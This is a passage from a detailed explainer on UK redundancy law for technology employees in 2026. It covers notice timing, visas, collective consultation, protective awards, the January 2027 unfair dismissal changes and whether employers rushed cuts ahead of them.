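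The leaving date may determine whether the next instalment vests. Suppose £6,000 of the engineer's shares will vest five weeks after the company gives notice. If the engineer remains employed for the six-week notice period, the shares will probably vest, leaving about £3,480 after tax. If the company ends the job at once and pays in lieu, the shares will probably lapse. Some plans stop vesting as soon as either side gives notice, so the engineer needs to read the rules before negotiating a date. Vesting shares of this kind count as earnings and are not covered by the £30,000 exemption.

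Bonuses raise similar problems because contracts often require the employee to be in the job, and not under notice, on the day the employer pays the bonus. An employer can waive that condition, and Clarkslegal lists a discretionary bonus as a possible part of an enhanced package. An engineer who leaves a month before the bonus date could gain more by asking for a share of the bonus than by arguing for an extra week's redundancy pay, even though the bonus is taxable.

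### Staff on sponsored visas

The leaving date also affects how long an employee on a Skilled Worker visa can stay in the UK. The visa depends on a job with a sponsoring employer, which must tell the Home Office within ten working days of the job ending. The Home Office then normally shortens the person's permission to stay to 60 days, unless it already expires sooner. Before it expires, they must apply to work for another licensed sponsor, apply for a different visa or leave the country. This deadline doesn't apply to people on visas that don't depend on an employer, such as Global Talent.

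Sponsored workers have longer to find a new sponsor if they stay employed through their notice period than if they are paid in lieu of notice. Suppose the employee with 23 months' service holds a sponsored visa and has three months' contractual notice. If the company keeps them employed at home throughout, they have about five months to find a new sponsor: the three months' notice and then, normally, 60 days. If the company ends the contract immediately and pays the three months in lieu, they get the same notice pay but have only about two months to find a sponsor. They also fall short of the two years' service needed for statutory redundancy pay.

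A sponsored employee may therefore do better to ask for a later leaving date than for a larger payment. The employer might readily agree, since three months' salary costs it about the same either way, apart from continued benefits and holiday accrual. It would still be useful for the employer to agree in writing that the employee can leave earlier if a new sponsor wants them to start before the notice ends.

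## Consultation before large cuts, and the penalty for skipping it

Section 188 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires an employer in Britain to consult representatives of the affected employees if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. The first dismissal cannot take effect until at least 30 days after consultation begins, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies.

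The 90 days is the period over which the employer plans to make the dismissals. The Act sets no minimum length for the talks themselves.

### Who counts towards the 20

Length of service doesn't affect who counts towards the consultation threshold, so an employee with 23 months' service counts as much as an engineer with six years. Volunteers generally count too (McDonald, 2026, *Collective redundancy consultation*). A company that wants 25 people to leave its Reading office still has to consult, even if it hopes ten will volunteer.

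The 1992 Act also defines redundancy more broadly than section 139 of the Employment Rights Act does, to cover any dismissal for reasons unrelated to the individual. A company that dismisses 25 engineers to rehire them on lower pay has to consult collectively, even though it needs as many engineers as before and owes no redundancy pay.

The 30-day and 45-day periods apply in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act originally required 90 days for 100 or more redundancies (*Part IV Industrial Relations*, 1992), and ministers halved this in 2013. Northern Ireland still requires 90 days for 100 or more redundancies, and 30 days for 20 to 99. A company closing a 150-person engineering centre in Belfast therefore has to wait twice as long as it would in Bristol.

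### From the proposal to notice

An employer that recognises an independent trade union for the employees concerned must consult that union. Otherwise it can consult an existing staff body that has authority to discuss redundancies, or have employees elect representatives. A technology company without a recognised union will often have to start with an election.

The candidates must be affected employees, every affected employee can vote, and the ballot must be secret as far as practicable. The employer decides how many representatives to have, but there must be enough to represent everyone affected. If the staff don't elect anyone within a reasonable time, the employer must give the required information to each affected employee instead.

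That information must be in writing and must cover:

- the reasons for the proposals
- how many employees of each kind the employer proposes to dismiss, and how many it has at the establishment
- how it proposes to select them
- how it will carry out the dismissals, and over what period
- how it will calculate any redundancy pay above the legal minimum
- how many agency workers it uses, where they work and what they do

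The last two items are especially useful to technology staff. Representatives can see the formula for enhanced pay while there is still time to argue for a better one. They can also ask why a company is keeping thirty agency software testers while planning to dismiss its own.

The talks must cover ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their consequences, and the employer must conduct them "with a view to reaching agreement". McDonald suggests discussing a recruitment freeze, retraining, shorter hours by agreement and voluntary redundancy. The employer can reject all of these, but only after considering them with an open mind. In *UK Coal Mining v NUM* (2007), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer closing a workplace must also consult about its reasons for the closure. Representatives at an office closing to free up money for data centres can therefore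 question that choice, although they cannot veto it.

Gateley's *Redundancy series employee representatives* points out that the collective duty is only to consult the representatives, who usually gather their colleagues' views. The employer also needs to consult each person individually to avoid unfair dismissal claims.

The employer must also notify the government on form HR1 (Baker McKenzie, *United Kingdom proposed changes to collective redundancy threshold*, 2026). It must send the form before giving anyone notice, and at least 30 or 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect, depending on the number of redundancies. Each representative gets a copy. An employer that fails to notify commits a criminal offence and can face an unlimited fine, according to *Make Work Pay* (2026), the UK government's consultation paper on changing these rules.

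In *Junk v Kühnel* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer cannot give notice of dismissal until it has finished consulting. But the 30 or 45 days run until the first dismissal *takes effect*, so an employee can spend part of that time under notice if consultation finishes early.

Suppose a London software company proposes 120 redundancies, including the engineer's. The talks end after four weeks and the company gives notice the same day. The engineer's six weeks' notice expires ten weeks after the talks began, which is past the 45-day minimum. The employee with 23 months' service is entitled to only one week's statutory notice, which would expire on day 35, so the company must employ that person for another ten days. The minimum period matters most to people with short notice and to anyone the company wants to dismiss immediately with pay in lieu of notice.

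In *Employment law changes tech businesses need to know about* (April 2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley recommended that technology employers build these periods into the timetable for any large cut. If a company's headquarters has promised investors savings by a certain date, the British part of the plan may run late.

### What counts as one establishment

Whether a company has to consult can depend on how it divides its workforce into establishments. The leading case arose from the collapse of two retail chains, Woolworths and Ethel Austin. The shopworkers' union Usdaw won protective awards, the penalty for failing to consult, for staff at the larger shops. But the tribunals treated each shop as a separate establishment, so about 4,400 people who worked in shops with fewer than 20 staff received no award.

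Usdaw argued that this made no sense when one employer was dismissing thousands of people at once for the same reason. In 2013 the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed and held that tribunals should disregard the words "at one establishment". For a time, any employer proposing 20 redundancies across the country had to consult.

The European Court of Justice reversed the position in 2015. It ruled that an establishment is the unit where the employer assigns the redundant workers to work, and that EU law did not require employers to add up redundancies across different units. The workers from the small shops lost their case, and employers again count redundancies site by site.

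Under earlier European rulings, an establishment is a distinct and reasonably permanent unit with its own workforce, equipment and organisation, set up to perform particular tasks. It doesn't need to be a separate company, or to have managers with the power to make redundancies. An ordinary office will usually qualify. A company making 30 redundancies in one building would have difficulty treating three product teams of ten as three establishments if they shared premises, support staff and senior managers.

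### Remote staff and small offices

Technology companies often have several small UK offices and some staff who work entirely from home. Irwin Mitchell's *New trigger for collective redundancies* (2026) notes that the duty to consult can arise at some of an employer's sites but not others.

Suppose a UK employer proposes 45 redundancies: 17 in Manchester, 13 in Edinburgh, 11 in London and four among engineers who work from home. No office reaches the threshold of 20 without the remote engineers. But if the employer has assigned all four to Manchester, that office has 21 redundancies and the employer must consult collectively there. The 24 people in Edinburgh and London still have no right to collective consultation.

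Evidence of which office a remote worker belongs to comes from their working arrangement. An engineer whose contract names the Manchester office, who reports to a manager there and goes in for team meetings, probably belongs to that office. The answer is less clear for someone who reports to a manager in Seattle and has never visited a British office.

Identifying the establishment is harder still if the employer has no UK office. If each home counted as an establishment, the company would never have to consult, however many people it dismissed, and a tribunal would probably be reluctant to accept that. The tribunal could instead treat the whole UK workforce, or a large team within it, as the establishment. Relying on this carries some risk, because the courts have not always favoured the larger unit. In *Seahorse Maritime v Nautilus International* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that each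 ship was a separate establishment for its crew, although one company employed the crews across the fleet.

For an employer in doubt, consulting everyone is the safer choice, and it costs far less than the maximum penalty.

### Cuts made in batches

When a company makes cuts in several rounds, section 188 requires it to leave out of the count any employees about whom collective consultation has already begun. If a company is consulting over 80 redundancies and then proposes 30 more at the same office, the second group is a separate exercise with a 30-day minimum. The 45-day period does not apply, even though the redundancies total 110.

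Cases where neither batch reaches 20 are more contentious. Suppose a company makes 15 people redundant in October and proposes another 15 redundancies in November. In a Spanish case, *Marclean Technologies* (2020), the European Court of Justice counted dismissals over any 90 consecutive days that included the worker's own dismissal, whether the others came before or after it. Under that approach, the two batches count together as 30.

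In *Micro Focus v Mildenhall*, a case about a software company, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took a different view of the British duty. It held that section 188 requires an employer to count the redundancies it is proposing now, without adding an earlier batch that was a separate proposal. On that view, the November group in the example would have no right to collective consultation.

This follows the wording of the section, which applies to an employer who "is proposing to dismiss", and it is practical, since employers can't consult people who have already left. It also gives employers an incentive to keep each round below 20. But the ruling protects employers only if the proposals really were separate. If the company had already decided in October that 30 people would go, it was proposing 30 redundancies from the start, whatever it announced. A budget or a spreadsheet of names from October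 could be enough to show this.

### Decisions taken abroad

A British subsidiary may learn of a cut only shortly before its staff do. The Act excuses an employer from full compliance when "special circumstances" make it impracticable, but the employer must prove them and still do whatever it reasonably can. In *Clarks of Hove v Bakers' Union* (1978), the Court of Appeal held that insolvency is not in itself a special circumstance, and that a sudden disaster might qualify but a gradual, foreseeable decline does not.

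If a person or company that controls the employer decides on the cuts, the employer cannot use that controller's failure to give it information as an excuse for not consulting under section 188. Suppose a parent company in California decides on Monday to cut 60 London jobs and tells its UK subsidiary on Wednesday that the workers must leave on Friday. As the employer, the subsidiary breaches section 188 if it obeys, even if its managers knew nothing before Wednesday.

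The European Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2009, in a case about the computer maker Fujitsu Siemens, which had closed a plant in Finland. It held that the duty to consult falls on the subsidiary that employs the staff. The duty arises only once the parent has identified the subsidiary where jobs may go, but the subsidiary must then finish consulting before it ends any contracts.

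These rules do not ensure that the talks achieve much. London managers with no authority to change the plan can do little more than pass on the representatives' suggestions. But if the parent company has already ruled out every alternative, the subsidiary will struggle to show that it consulted with a view to reaching agreement.

### The protective award

When an employer fails to consult properly, a tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a protective award of up to 180 days' pay. The maximum was 90 days until 6 April 2026. Lewis Silkin's *In the middle of implementing collective redundancies* (2026) notes that there is no limit on the daily amount of pay, so the £751 weekly cap does not apply.

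The award is a week's pay for each week of the protected period, so the 180-day maximum comes to about 25.7 weeks' pay. The table compares this maximum with statutory redundancy pay for the engineer, the colleague with 23 months' service and a customer support worker with six years' service, all between the ages of 22 and 40.

| Employee | Statutory redundancy pay | Old maximum award (90 days) | New maximum award (180 days) |
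|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, £90,000 a year, six years' service | £4,506 | £22,253 | £44,505 |
| Colleague, £90,000 a year, 23 months' service | £0 | £22,253 | £44,505 |
| Support worker, £600 a week, six years' service | £3,600 | £7,714 | £15,429 |

The engineer's maximum award is almost ten times the statutory redundancy payment. The colleague with 23 months' service could get just as much, because employees don't need a minimum length of service to qualify. The award is also payable on top of notice pay.

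The tribunal sets the number of days' pay at what it considers "just and equitable", given the seriousness of the employer's failure. In *Susie Radin v GMB* (2004), about a clothing manufacturer that closed its factory, the Court of Appeal said that the award is meant to punish the employer, not to compensate staff for their losses. If there was no consultation, the tribunal should start from the maximum and reduce it only if mitigating circumstances justify that. The employer could not avoid the award by arguing that consultation would have made no difference. Finding another job a week after dismissal does not reduce an engineer's award either.

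A partial attempt at consultation can reduce the award. The tribunals gave eligible Woolworths staff 60 days' pay and those at Ethel Austin the full 90. *Susie Radin* predates the 180-day limit, but its reasoning does not depend on the size of the limit, so a tribunal will probably start at 180 days' pay if a technology company consults nobody.

The higher limit increases the financial risk of skipping consultation. Keeping the engineer on full salary for 45 days costs about £11,126. The maximum award was twice that before April and is now four times that. For 120 employees on the same salary, the company would risk £5.3 million to save £1.3 million. Some employers used to "buy out" consultation by paying staff extra to leave at once, which Lewis Silkin warns has become significantly riskier and more expensive.

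### Who can claim, and how to lose the award

If the employer held no election for employee representatives, or an unfair one, any affected employee can bring a claim. If representatives were properly chosen and the complaint is about how the employer dealt with them, the representatives must bring it. If the employer recognises a union and failed to consult it, the union must bring the claim.

A union's claim can secure an award for everyone in the group it represents. But in *Independent Insurance v Aspinall* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employee who claims as an individual wins an award only for themselves. In a technology company with no union and no elected representatives, colleagues who wait to see how the first claim turns out may run out of time to bring their own.

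Section 189 of the Act, as it stood in May 2026, allowed three months to bring a claim from the date the last of the dismissals took effect. According to *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a notice from the Eastern No5 Branch of the communications union CWU, the limit for most tribunal claims rose to six months for events on or after 1 October. Claiming within three months avoids any argument about whether the longer limit applies. In *Your Redundancy Protections*, the UK government advises staff to keep copies of every consultation document and notice they receive, and the first layoff email is also worth keeping.

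An employee can lose part of the award by unreasonably refusing suitable alternative work, by leaving unreasonably during the protected period, or by giving the employer grounds to dismiss them fairly for a reason other than redundancy. They lose the pay for the time they would otherwise have been employed.

*Protective Awards doubled through the Employment Rights Act*, an article by the trade union Community, describes the change as a significant increase in the "cost of failure" for employers. Staff can get the award even if the employer is insolvent, as the article points out, but the government then pays only a small part of it. The government treats the award as unpaid wages and covers at most eight weeks of them, up to the usual limit of £751 a week. The engineer would receive no more than £6,008 of the £44,505, and less if the company also owed ordinary wages. The engineer would have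 to claim the rest from whatever the company has left.

Doubling the award therefore puts much more pressure on a profitable company than on a startup about to fail. The startup's directors may stop paying salaries and dismiss everyone the same day, knowing that neither they nor their investors will normally have to pay the award.

### Which dismissals the 180-day limit covers

The regulations that introduced the higher limit provide that it "does not apply in relation to dismissals taking effect before 6th April 2026". A dismissal takes effect when the employment ends. An engineer who left on 30 April is therefore not excluded by having received notice in February, but one who left on 5 April can get no more than 90 days' pay.

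If every dismissal in a round took effect on or after 6 April, the 180-day limit applies. The dispute is over rounds with dismissals on both sides of that date. Suppose a company dismissed a first group on 31 March and the engineer on 30 April, after the same defective consultation. The UK government's guidance for employers, *Collective Redundancy*, states that the change applies to dismissals on or after 6 April. Under that rule, the engineer could receive up to £44,505. Burges Salmon's *Coming up on the ERA* also reads the regulations as covering dismissals from that date, including those where consultation was already under way.

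Lewis Silkin thinks the better legal view is that the whole round stays under the old limit, which would halve the engineer's maximum to £22,253. Under the Act, a tribunal makes one protective award for one protected period, which begins when the first dismissal takes effect or on the date of the award, whichever is earlier. It would be odd for that period to last 90 days for some employees and 180 for others. This argument from the Act's wording is strong, but the regulations do not settle the point. The guidance page is simpler and more generous, but it has no legal force.

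The question affects only rounds in progress in early April. For technology cuts announced later in 2026, the first dismissal falls after the change, so the limit is 180 days.

### The planned employer-wide threshold

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will partly restore the protection that Usdaw sought for the Woolworths staff. An employer will still have to consult if it proposes 20 redundancies at one establishment, and will also have to consult if its proposed redundancies across all its sites reach a new threshold. The original 2024 bill would have removed the words "at one establishment", but ministers changed it in Parliament.

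The new test is not yet in operation, and the government does not appear to have settled the threshold. In its February to May 2026 consultation, the UK government preferred a single figure between 250 and 1,000 redundancies within 90 days. Its alternative was 250 for employers with fewer than 2,500 staff, 500 for those with 2,500 to 9,999, and 750 for larger ones. Parliament has to approve the choice (Department for Business and Trade, *Make Work Pay*, 2026).

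An April version of the official timetable, the UK government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), gave the start date only as 2027. Officials added more detailed dates on 22 October, according to the update history of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026) summarises the new timetable and lists the threshold change for April 2027, but does not give the new threshold figure.

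The employers' case against a low threshold is that it would keep the largest companies constantly consulting, since a business with tens of thousands of staff may lose a few hundred posts every quarter for unconnected reasons. They would also have to track redundancies across every site. The government accepted much of this, and made avoiding constant consultation one of its principles for setting the threshold.

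In the Woolworths case, the unions argued that an employee's right to be consulted should not depend on how many colleagues worked in the same building. The government partly accepted this. It says in its paper that in the worst cases thousands of employees have missed out on consultation because their employer spread the cuts across many sites. It rejected a threshold based purely on a percentage of staff, because at 10% an employer with 50,000 employees could make 4,999 redundancies without reaching it.

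The government's estimates suggest that the choice of number matters a good deal:

| Redundancies needed across the employer | Employees who could be in scope | Extra consultations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15.9 million | 97 |
| 500 | 14.7 million | 41 |
| 750 | 13.8 million | 27 |
| 1,000 | 13.1 million | 19 |

The millions of people in the middle column work for employers large enough to reach the threshold one day, and most already have some protection from the 20-person test. The number of extra consultations is a better guide to what would change. Even with a threshold of 250, there would be fewer than two a week across the whole economy, and the UK government says its figures may be too high. That weakens the objection about constant consultation, at least for employers in general, but it also means the reform would help far fewer people than those millions.

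The new test would do little for staff in small technology offices. The American company with 45 redundancies spread across Britain would fall far below the threshold. An employer could propose 19 redundancies at each of 13 offices, 247 in all, and still have no duty to consult collectively. The test would be more useful to remote staff at a large employer, because once the total reached the threshold, nobody would need to argue about which office they belonged to.

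The government also plans a statutory code of practice on collective redundancies. Tribunals can already adjust a protective award by up to 25% for an unreasonable failure to follow a relevant code. If the new code carries the same sanction, the engineer's maximum would rise from £44,505 to about £55,600.

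## Unfair dismissal claims and the change of January 2027

An employer can follow all the collective rules and still dismiss an engineer unfairly. The engineer can then claim compensation from an employment tribunal, on top of any protective award. Until the end of 2026, an employee normally needs two years' service to bring this claim. From 1 January 2027, six months will be enough, and the limit on compensation will be abolished.

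### What makes a redundancy dismissal fair

The employer has to show that redundancy was the real reason for the dismissal. Under section 98(4) of the Employment Rights Act, the tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing the employee for that reason, given the employer's size and resources. The tribunal cannot find the dismissal unfair just because it would have chosen someone else.

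In *Polkey v A E Dayton Services* (1987), Lord Bridge said in the House of Lords that a reasonable employer normally warns and consults the affected employees or their representatives, selects people for redundancy on a fair basis, and takes reasonable steps to find them other work in the organisation.

Selection starts with a pool, the group from which the employer chooses. Suppose a company needs to cut three of its twelve Android developers, and its eight iPhone developers regularly do the same work. The company has considerable freedom in choosing the pool, but if it leaves out the iPhone developers, it should be able to explain why. A pool of one is riskier. In *Mogane v Bradford Teaching Hospitals* (2022), a hospital trust picked the nurse whose fixed-term contract was due to end first, so consultation could not affect the choice. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the dismissal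 was unfair.

An employer's search for other jobs it could offer matters even when the selection was sound. A company that dismisses an engineer while its AI team is advertising for people with similar skills will have to explain why it didn't consider the engineer for one of those posts.

### Haycocks and the American scoring matrix

Joseph de Bank Haycocks worked for ADP RPO UK, the British subsidiary of an American company, in a team of 16 who recruited staff for Goldman Sachs. The pandemic roughly halved the bank's demand for recruitment. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Haycocks v ADP RPO UK Ltd* (2023), the UK manager received a standard selection matrix from the American parent in early June 2020 and scored everyone in the team from 1 to 4 on 17 subjective criteria, and Haycocks came last. After the scoring, the company decided on 18 June to cut the team to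 14, and it began consultation on 30 June.

Haycocks attended three meetings and received a dismissal letter at the last, on 14 July, without having seen his scores. Haycocks was the only person ADP forced out, because a colleague had volunteered to leave. He had his own scores by the time of his internal appeal, but ADP never showed him anyone else's.

The employment tribunal found the dismissal fair. The manager had scored in good faith, Haycocks could not show that he deserved a higher ranking, and ADP had handled his appeal conscientiously.

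The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed this in November 2023. It held that ADP should have consulted the workforce while its plans were still at a formative stage, and that the internal appeal could not make up for its failure to do so. It also criticised the matrix, saying that using American criteria solely because the employer belonged to a global group would not reflect good industrial relations in the UK.

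In October 2024 the Court of Appeal restored the original decision. *ADP RPO UK Limited v Haycocks* (2024), by Littleton Chambers, which represented ADP, explains that the court rejected any general requirement to consult the whole workforce when fewer than 20 jobs are at risk. Employers must consult while the employee "can realistically still influence the decision". MacPhail's *Small scale redundancies* (2024) notes that the court agreed that scoring people before consulting them was bad practice. But ADP could still have redone the scoring if someone had persuaded it that the criteria were flawed, and Haycocks had not challenged them before his dismissal. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

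The ruling favours employers, but they still can't limit individual meetings to personal circumstances. Lord Justice Underhill said that if employers commonly believed they could, "the sooner they are disabused of it the better". An engineer can therefore use a one-to-one meeting to ask why the company is keeping its contractors, or why it needs to cut the team at all. Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented Haycocks, says it is also good practice to let staff comment on the criteria before anyone applies them. Given how the case ended, an engineer who thinks the criteria are unfair should object in writing before the dismissal.

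### If software ranked the staff

The closest guidance on marking by software comes from *British Aerospace v Green*, a 1995 case about ordinary scoring. The Court of Appeal said that "every system has to be examined for its own inherent fairness". That covers the criteria, the method of marking and the consultation. The principle does not depend on whether a manager or a program did the marking.

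Suppose a company uses software to rank forty engineers by code changes, closed tickets and comments from colleagues, and dismisses the bottom ten. A tribunal would probably want to know what data the software used, how it weighted them, and whether they were relevant to the remaining work. An engineer who spends months fixing old code may produce few changes and still be very valuable. The tribunal would also want to know how the software treated absence. If an engineer was on maternity leave for half the period and the software counted output without adjusting for that, the employer could face a discrimination claim as well.

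The employer would need a witness who could explain the result. A manager who can only say that the engineer scored 41 and the cut-off was 45 will struggle to show that the selection was reasonable. Data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention when an employer makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means.

ADP won in *Haycocks* because its managers were willing to reconsider the scores. But if headquarters in California runs the ranking and the London managers have no power to correct or override it, headquarters may have made the real decision before consultation began, so the meetings could not have influenced it.

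Getting the evidence may be difficult. When British Aerospace made 530 of its 7,000 workers redundant, 235 of them claimed unfair dismissal and asked for the assessments of everyone who had kept their job. The court refused because disclosure on that scale would have made the proceedings take too long. An engineer who identifies a specific fault, such as missing data from one project, has a better chance of getting the relevant records than one who asks for all forty scores.

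### What a successful claim is worth in 2026

The basic award is one of two parts of unfair dismissal compensation. Tribunals calculate it in much the same way as statutory redundancy pay, with the same £751 weekly cap, and deduct any redundancy payment the employee has already received. The engineer with six years' service would have a basic award of £4,506, which a redundancy payment of the same amount would reduce to zero.

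The compensatory award covers what the employee lost by the unfair dismissal, mainly earnings until they find comparable work, which they must make reasonable efforts to look for. The law limits this award to the lower of £123,543 and 52 weeks' gross pay. According to *Latest increases to UK employment tribunal awards and statutory payments* (Paz, 2026), the £123,543 figure applies to employment that ended on or after 6 April 2026. Anyone earning less than that a year is limited to 52 weeks' pay, which is £90,000 for the engineer and £31,200 for a support worker on £600 a week.

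Few people get near their limit. The engineer takes home about £62,757 a year, so they would have to be out of work for more than 17 months to lose £90,000 in pay, though lost pension contributions and shares would shorten that time.

The award also falls if the employer would probably have dismissed the employee anyway. In *Polkey* the House of Lords held that an employer cannot defend an unfair procedure by arguing that a fair one would have made no difference. The tribunal instead considers that argument when it sets compensation. If consultation would only have delayed the engineer's dismissal by four weeks, the award might be four weeks' take-home pay, or about £4,827. If there was an even chance that the engineer would have kept the job under a fair selection, the tribunal can halve the award.

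Enhanced redundancy pay reduces the award further, because the employer gets credit for whatever it paid above the basic award. In *Digital Equipment v Clements*, the Court of Appeal held that this deduction comes after any percentage reduction. The table assumes that the engineer finds an equally well-paid job six months after the notice period, and that the tribunal finds a 50% chance that a fair process would still have led to dismissal. The right-hand column assumes a contract that promises two weeks' actual pay per year of service, with no settlement agreement.

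| | Statutory redundancy pay (£4,506) | Contractual redundancy pay (£20,769) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' lost take-home pay | £31,379 | £31,379 |
| After a 50% reduction | £15,689 | £15,689 |
| Deduction for redundancy pay above the basic award | £0 | £16,263 |
| Compensatory award | £15,689 | £0 |

An engineer with a good contractual package may therefore win the case and receive nothing more.

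### What changes on 1 January 2027

The Labour government had promised protection from the first day of employment but compromised on six months. On 2 December, RealBusiness' *Unfair dismissal after six months from January 2027* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. A later government could not easily lengthen the six months, because ministers have lost the power to change the period by regulations (Rosney and Daly, *Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026).

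*Unfair dismissal rights*, a UK government page for employees, estimates that 6.3 million people have between six months' and two years' service. Anyone hired on or before 1 July 2026 and still employed will gain protection from unfair dismissal on 1 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). People hired later must first complete six months' service. The government's page for employers, also called *Unfair dismissal rights*, says that the changes do not apply in Northern Ireland and that letting a fixed-term contract expire counts as a dismissal. A developer on a nine-month contract that ends in January could therefore challenge a refusal to renew it.

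Whether the new rules cover a dismissal depends on its "effective date of termination". Like the relevant date for redundancy pay, this is normally the day the notice expires, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Someone given notice in November may therefore benefit if the notice runs into the new year.

If employees are dismissed without notice in the last week of December 2026, the law adds their missing week of statutory notice to their service, as it does for redundancy pay. It does not add that week when deciding whether the compensation limit applies. Withers' *Changes to unfair dismissal law* (2026) warns that a few people will therefore gain the right to claim unfair dismissal but not the right to unlimited compensation.

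| Employee | What the employer does | Employment ends | Can claim? | Limit on compensatory award? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, six years' service | Gives six weeks' notice on 13 November | 25 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, £90,000 |
| Engineer, six years' service | Gives six weeks' notice on 27 November | 8 January 2027 | Yes | No |
| Engineer, six years' service | Dismisses on 27 November with pay in lieu | 27 November 2026 | Yes | Yes, £90,000 |
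| Colleague, 23 months' service | Dismisses on 1 December with pay in lieu | 1 December 2026 | No | Does not arise |
| Colleague, 23 months' service | Dismisses on 28 December with pay in lieu | 28 December 2026 | Yes, because of the added week | Yes, £90,000 |
| Colleague, 23 months' service | Gives three months' notice on 1 December | 1 March 2027 | Yes | No |
| Developer hired on 1 May 2026 | Gives one month's notice on 10 December | 10 January 2027 | Yes | No |
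| Developer hired on 1 August 2026 | Gives one month's notice on 10 December | 10 January 2027 | No | Does not arise |

The added week will also matter after the January 2027 change. The law firm Payne Hicks Beach warns that an employee dismissed without notice after five months and three weeks may qualify to claim unfair dismissal.

The government's list of changes does not include the two-year rule for statutory redundancy pay, so an employee laid off after ten months in 2027 will be able to challenge the dismissal but will get no redundancy payment. An employee with 23 months' service who won a claim would get a basic award of £751 for one full year of service, because that award has no two-year rule.

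Removing the limit does not change how tribunals measure loss, and the government says the vast majority of awards are already well below the limit. The people most likely to benefit are highly paid, slow to find comparable work, or owed valuable shares. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, lists the loss of share options among the matters tribunals will have to consider. If the engineer spends a year out of work and also loses shares worth £40,000 after tax, the total loss is £102,757. The 2026 rules would cap the award at £90,000, while the 2027 rules would allow the engineer to recover the full loss, subject to the usual reductions.

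The change may affect settlements more widely than awards. Faegre Drinker (2026) expects both sides to find it harder to value a claim once awards have no maximum. An employer that wants certainty may pay more to settle.

### How long an employee has to claim

The October 2026 rise in tribunal time limits from three months to six also covers unfair dismissal. Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits* explains that the limits are one day short of three or six months and run from the effective date of termination, so the longer limit applies only if the job ends on or after 1 October. An engineer whose job ended on 25 September has until 24 December 2026 to claim. One who received six weeks' notice on 1 September and left on 13 October has until 12 April 2027.

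The longer limit started on different dates for different claims. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes a separate date for breach of contract claims in Scotland, which the official timetable gave as 9 November. Employees who say their employer dismissed them for certain prohibited reasons, such as union activity, can ask for interim relief only within seven days.

The employee has to notify Acas before going to the tribunal. Doing so before the time limit expires pauses it while Acas tries to settle the dispute. An internal appeal does not pause the limit, so an engineer waiting for the company's answer can lose the right to claim. A judge can accept a late claim but rarely does.

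Faegre Drinker reports that tribunals in some regions are setting hearing dates several years after the dismissal. An engineer who needs money for next month's rent may reasonably prefer a smaller settlement now.

### Did employers hurry cuts to beat the new law?

*Why Finance and Tech Employers Are Rushing to Cut Jobs* (International Business Times UK, 15 August 2026) presented the rush as a fact in its headline. Its summary was more cautious and mentioned economic pressures and AI investment alongside the new law.

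The idea that employers would act before January had been in the press since at least June. Stenlund (2026) wrote in *Finansbolag skyndar sig att säga upp*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, that several law firms had seen employers trying to make staff changes before January, especially in highly paid posts. Forsters' *Jo Keddie comments in the Financial Times on rising unfair dismissal risk* described clients reviewing performance more closely and bringing forward decisions that could lead to departures. In City AM's *Businesses to rush redundancies ahead of new Employment Rights changes*, Stefan Martin of the law firm Hogan Lovells predicted a "clean up" by the end of the year.

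The most specific account, *Senior exec layoffs surge as firms brace for major employment law change* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), appeared in July and quoted Merrill April, a partner at the law firm CM Murray, on a "massive uptick in inquiries" from senior staff. One executive had a consultation meeting on a Friday and another the following Monday. The lawyer considered slow growth and AI as explanations, but attributed the timing and speed of the layoffs to the end of the compensation limit.

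Employment lawyers see these departures early, and the fact that several firms described the same pattern gives their accounts some weight. But they hear mainly from people in disputes, and they sell advice about the new law. They describe enquiries, plans and expectations. Most of the cases they describe are individual senior departures, many of them over performance, which differ from a technology company closing a team of sixty.

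The motive is plausible for some employees. HMRC estimated that about 840,000 people earned more than the £123,543 limit in 2025–26, according to Stenlund, and an employer unsure of its case against one of them has a reason to act before January. The reason is simpler for staff hired in 2025 or early 2026, most of whom cannot claim unfair dismissal until then. If the redundancy is genuine and the process is fair, though, waiting costs the employer only extra salary, because redundancy pay stays the same and there is no unfair dismissal award to limit. Holding one meeting on a Friday and the next on Monday makes an unfair dismissal more likely. April also said that some employers were picking out people who had taken leave. Those people may have discrimination claims, which need no minimum service and have never had this limit, so hurrying would not protect the employer from them.

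Redundancy statistics do not yet show a rush. *Jobs apocalypse* (Hunt and Grice, 2026) found that Britain's biggest businesses had cut more than 130,000 jobs over two years, but a two-year total cannot show whether cuts accelerated as January approached, and this one isn't specific to finance or technology. The Office for National Statistics normally publishes its redundancy estimate for October to December in February, so official figures for the most relevant months are not yet available. HR1 notifications arrive sooner, but they cover only proposals for 20 or more redundancies and would miss the senior departures the lawyers describe.

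A rise in job cuts in late 2026 could still have other causes. Many companies set next year's staffing budgets in the autumn, and American technology companies were cutting jobs worldwide, including in countries where the British law has no effect. Better evidence that the law caused the rise would be an increase in Britain that did not occur in similar countries, was concentrated among people with less than two years' service or very high pay, and was followed by a fall early in 2027.

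The law probably has at most a minor influence on the timing of large technology redundancy rounds. A company proposing 100 or more redundancies at one site had to start consulting by mid-November to end any of those jobs before the new year. A company that starts in December will dismiss people under the new rules.

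## TikTok's London moderators

TikTok, the video platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, cut about 400 jobs in London in late 2025. Seven former employees have brought two tribunal claims alleging that the company dismissed them for supporting a trade union. A dismissal for that reason is automatically unfair, so a tribunal would not apply the ordinary test of whether the employer acted reasonably.

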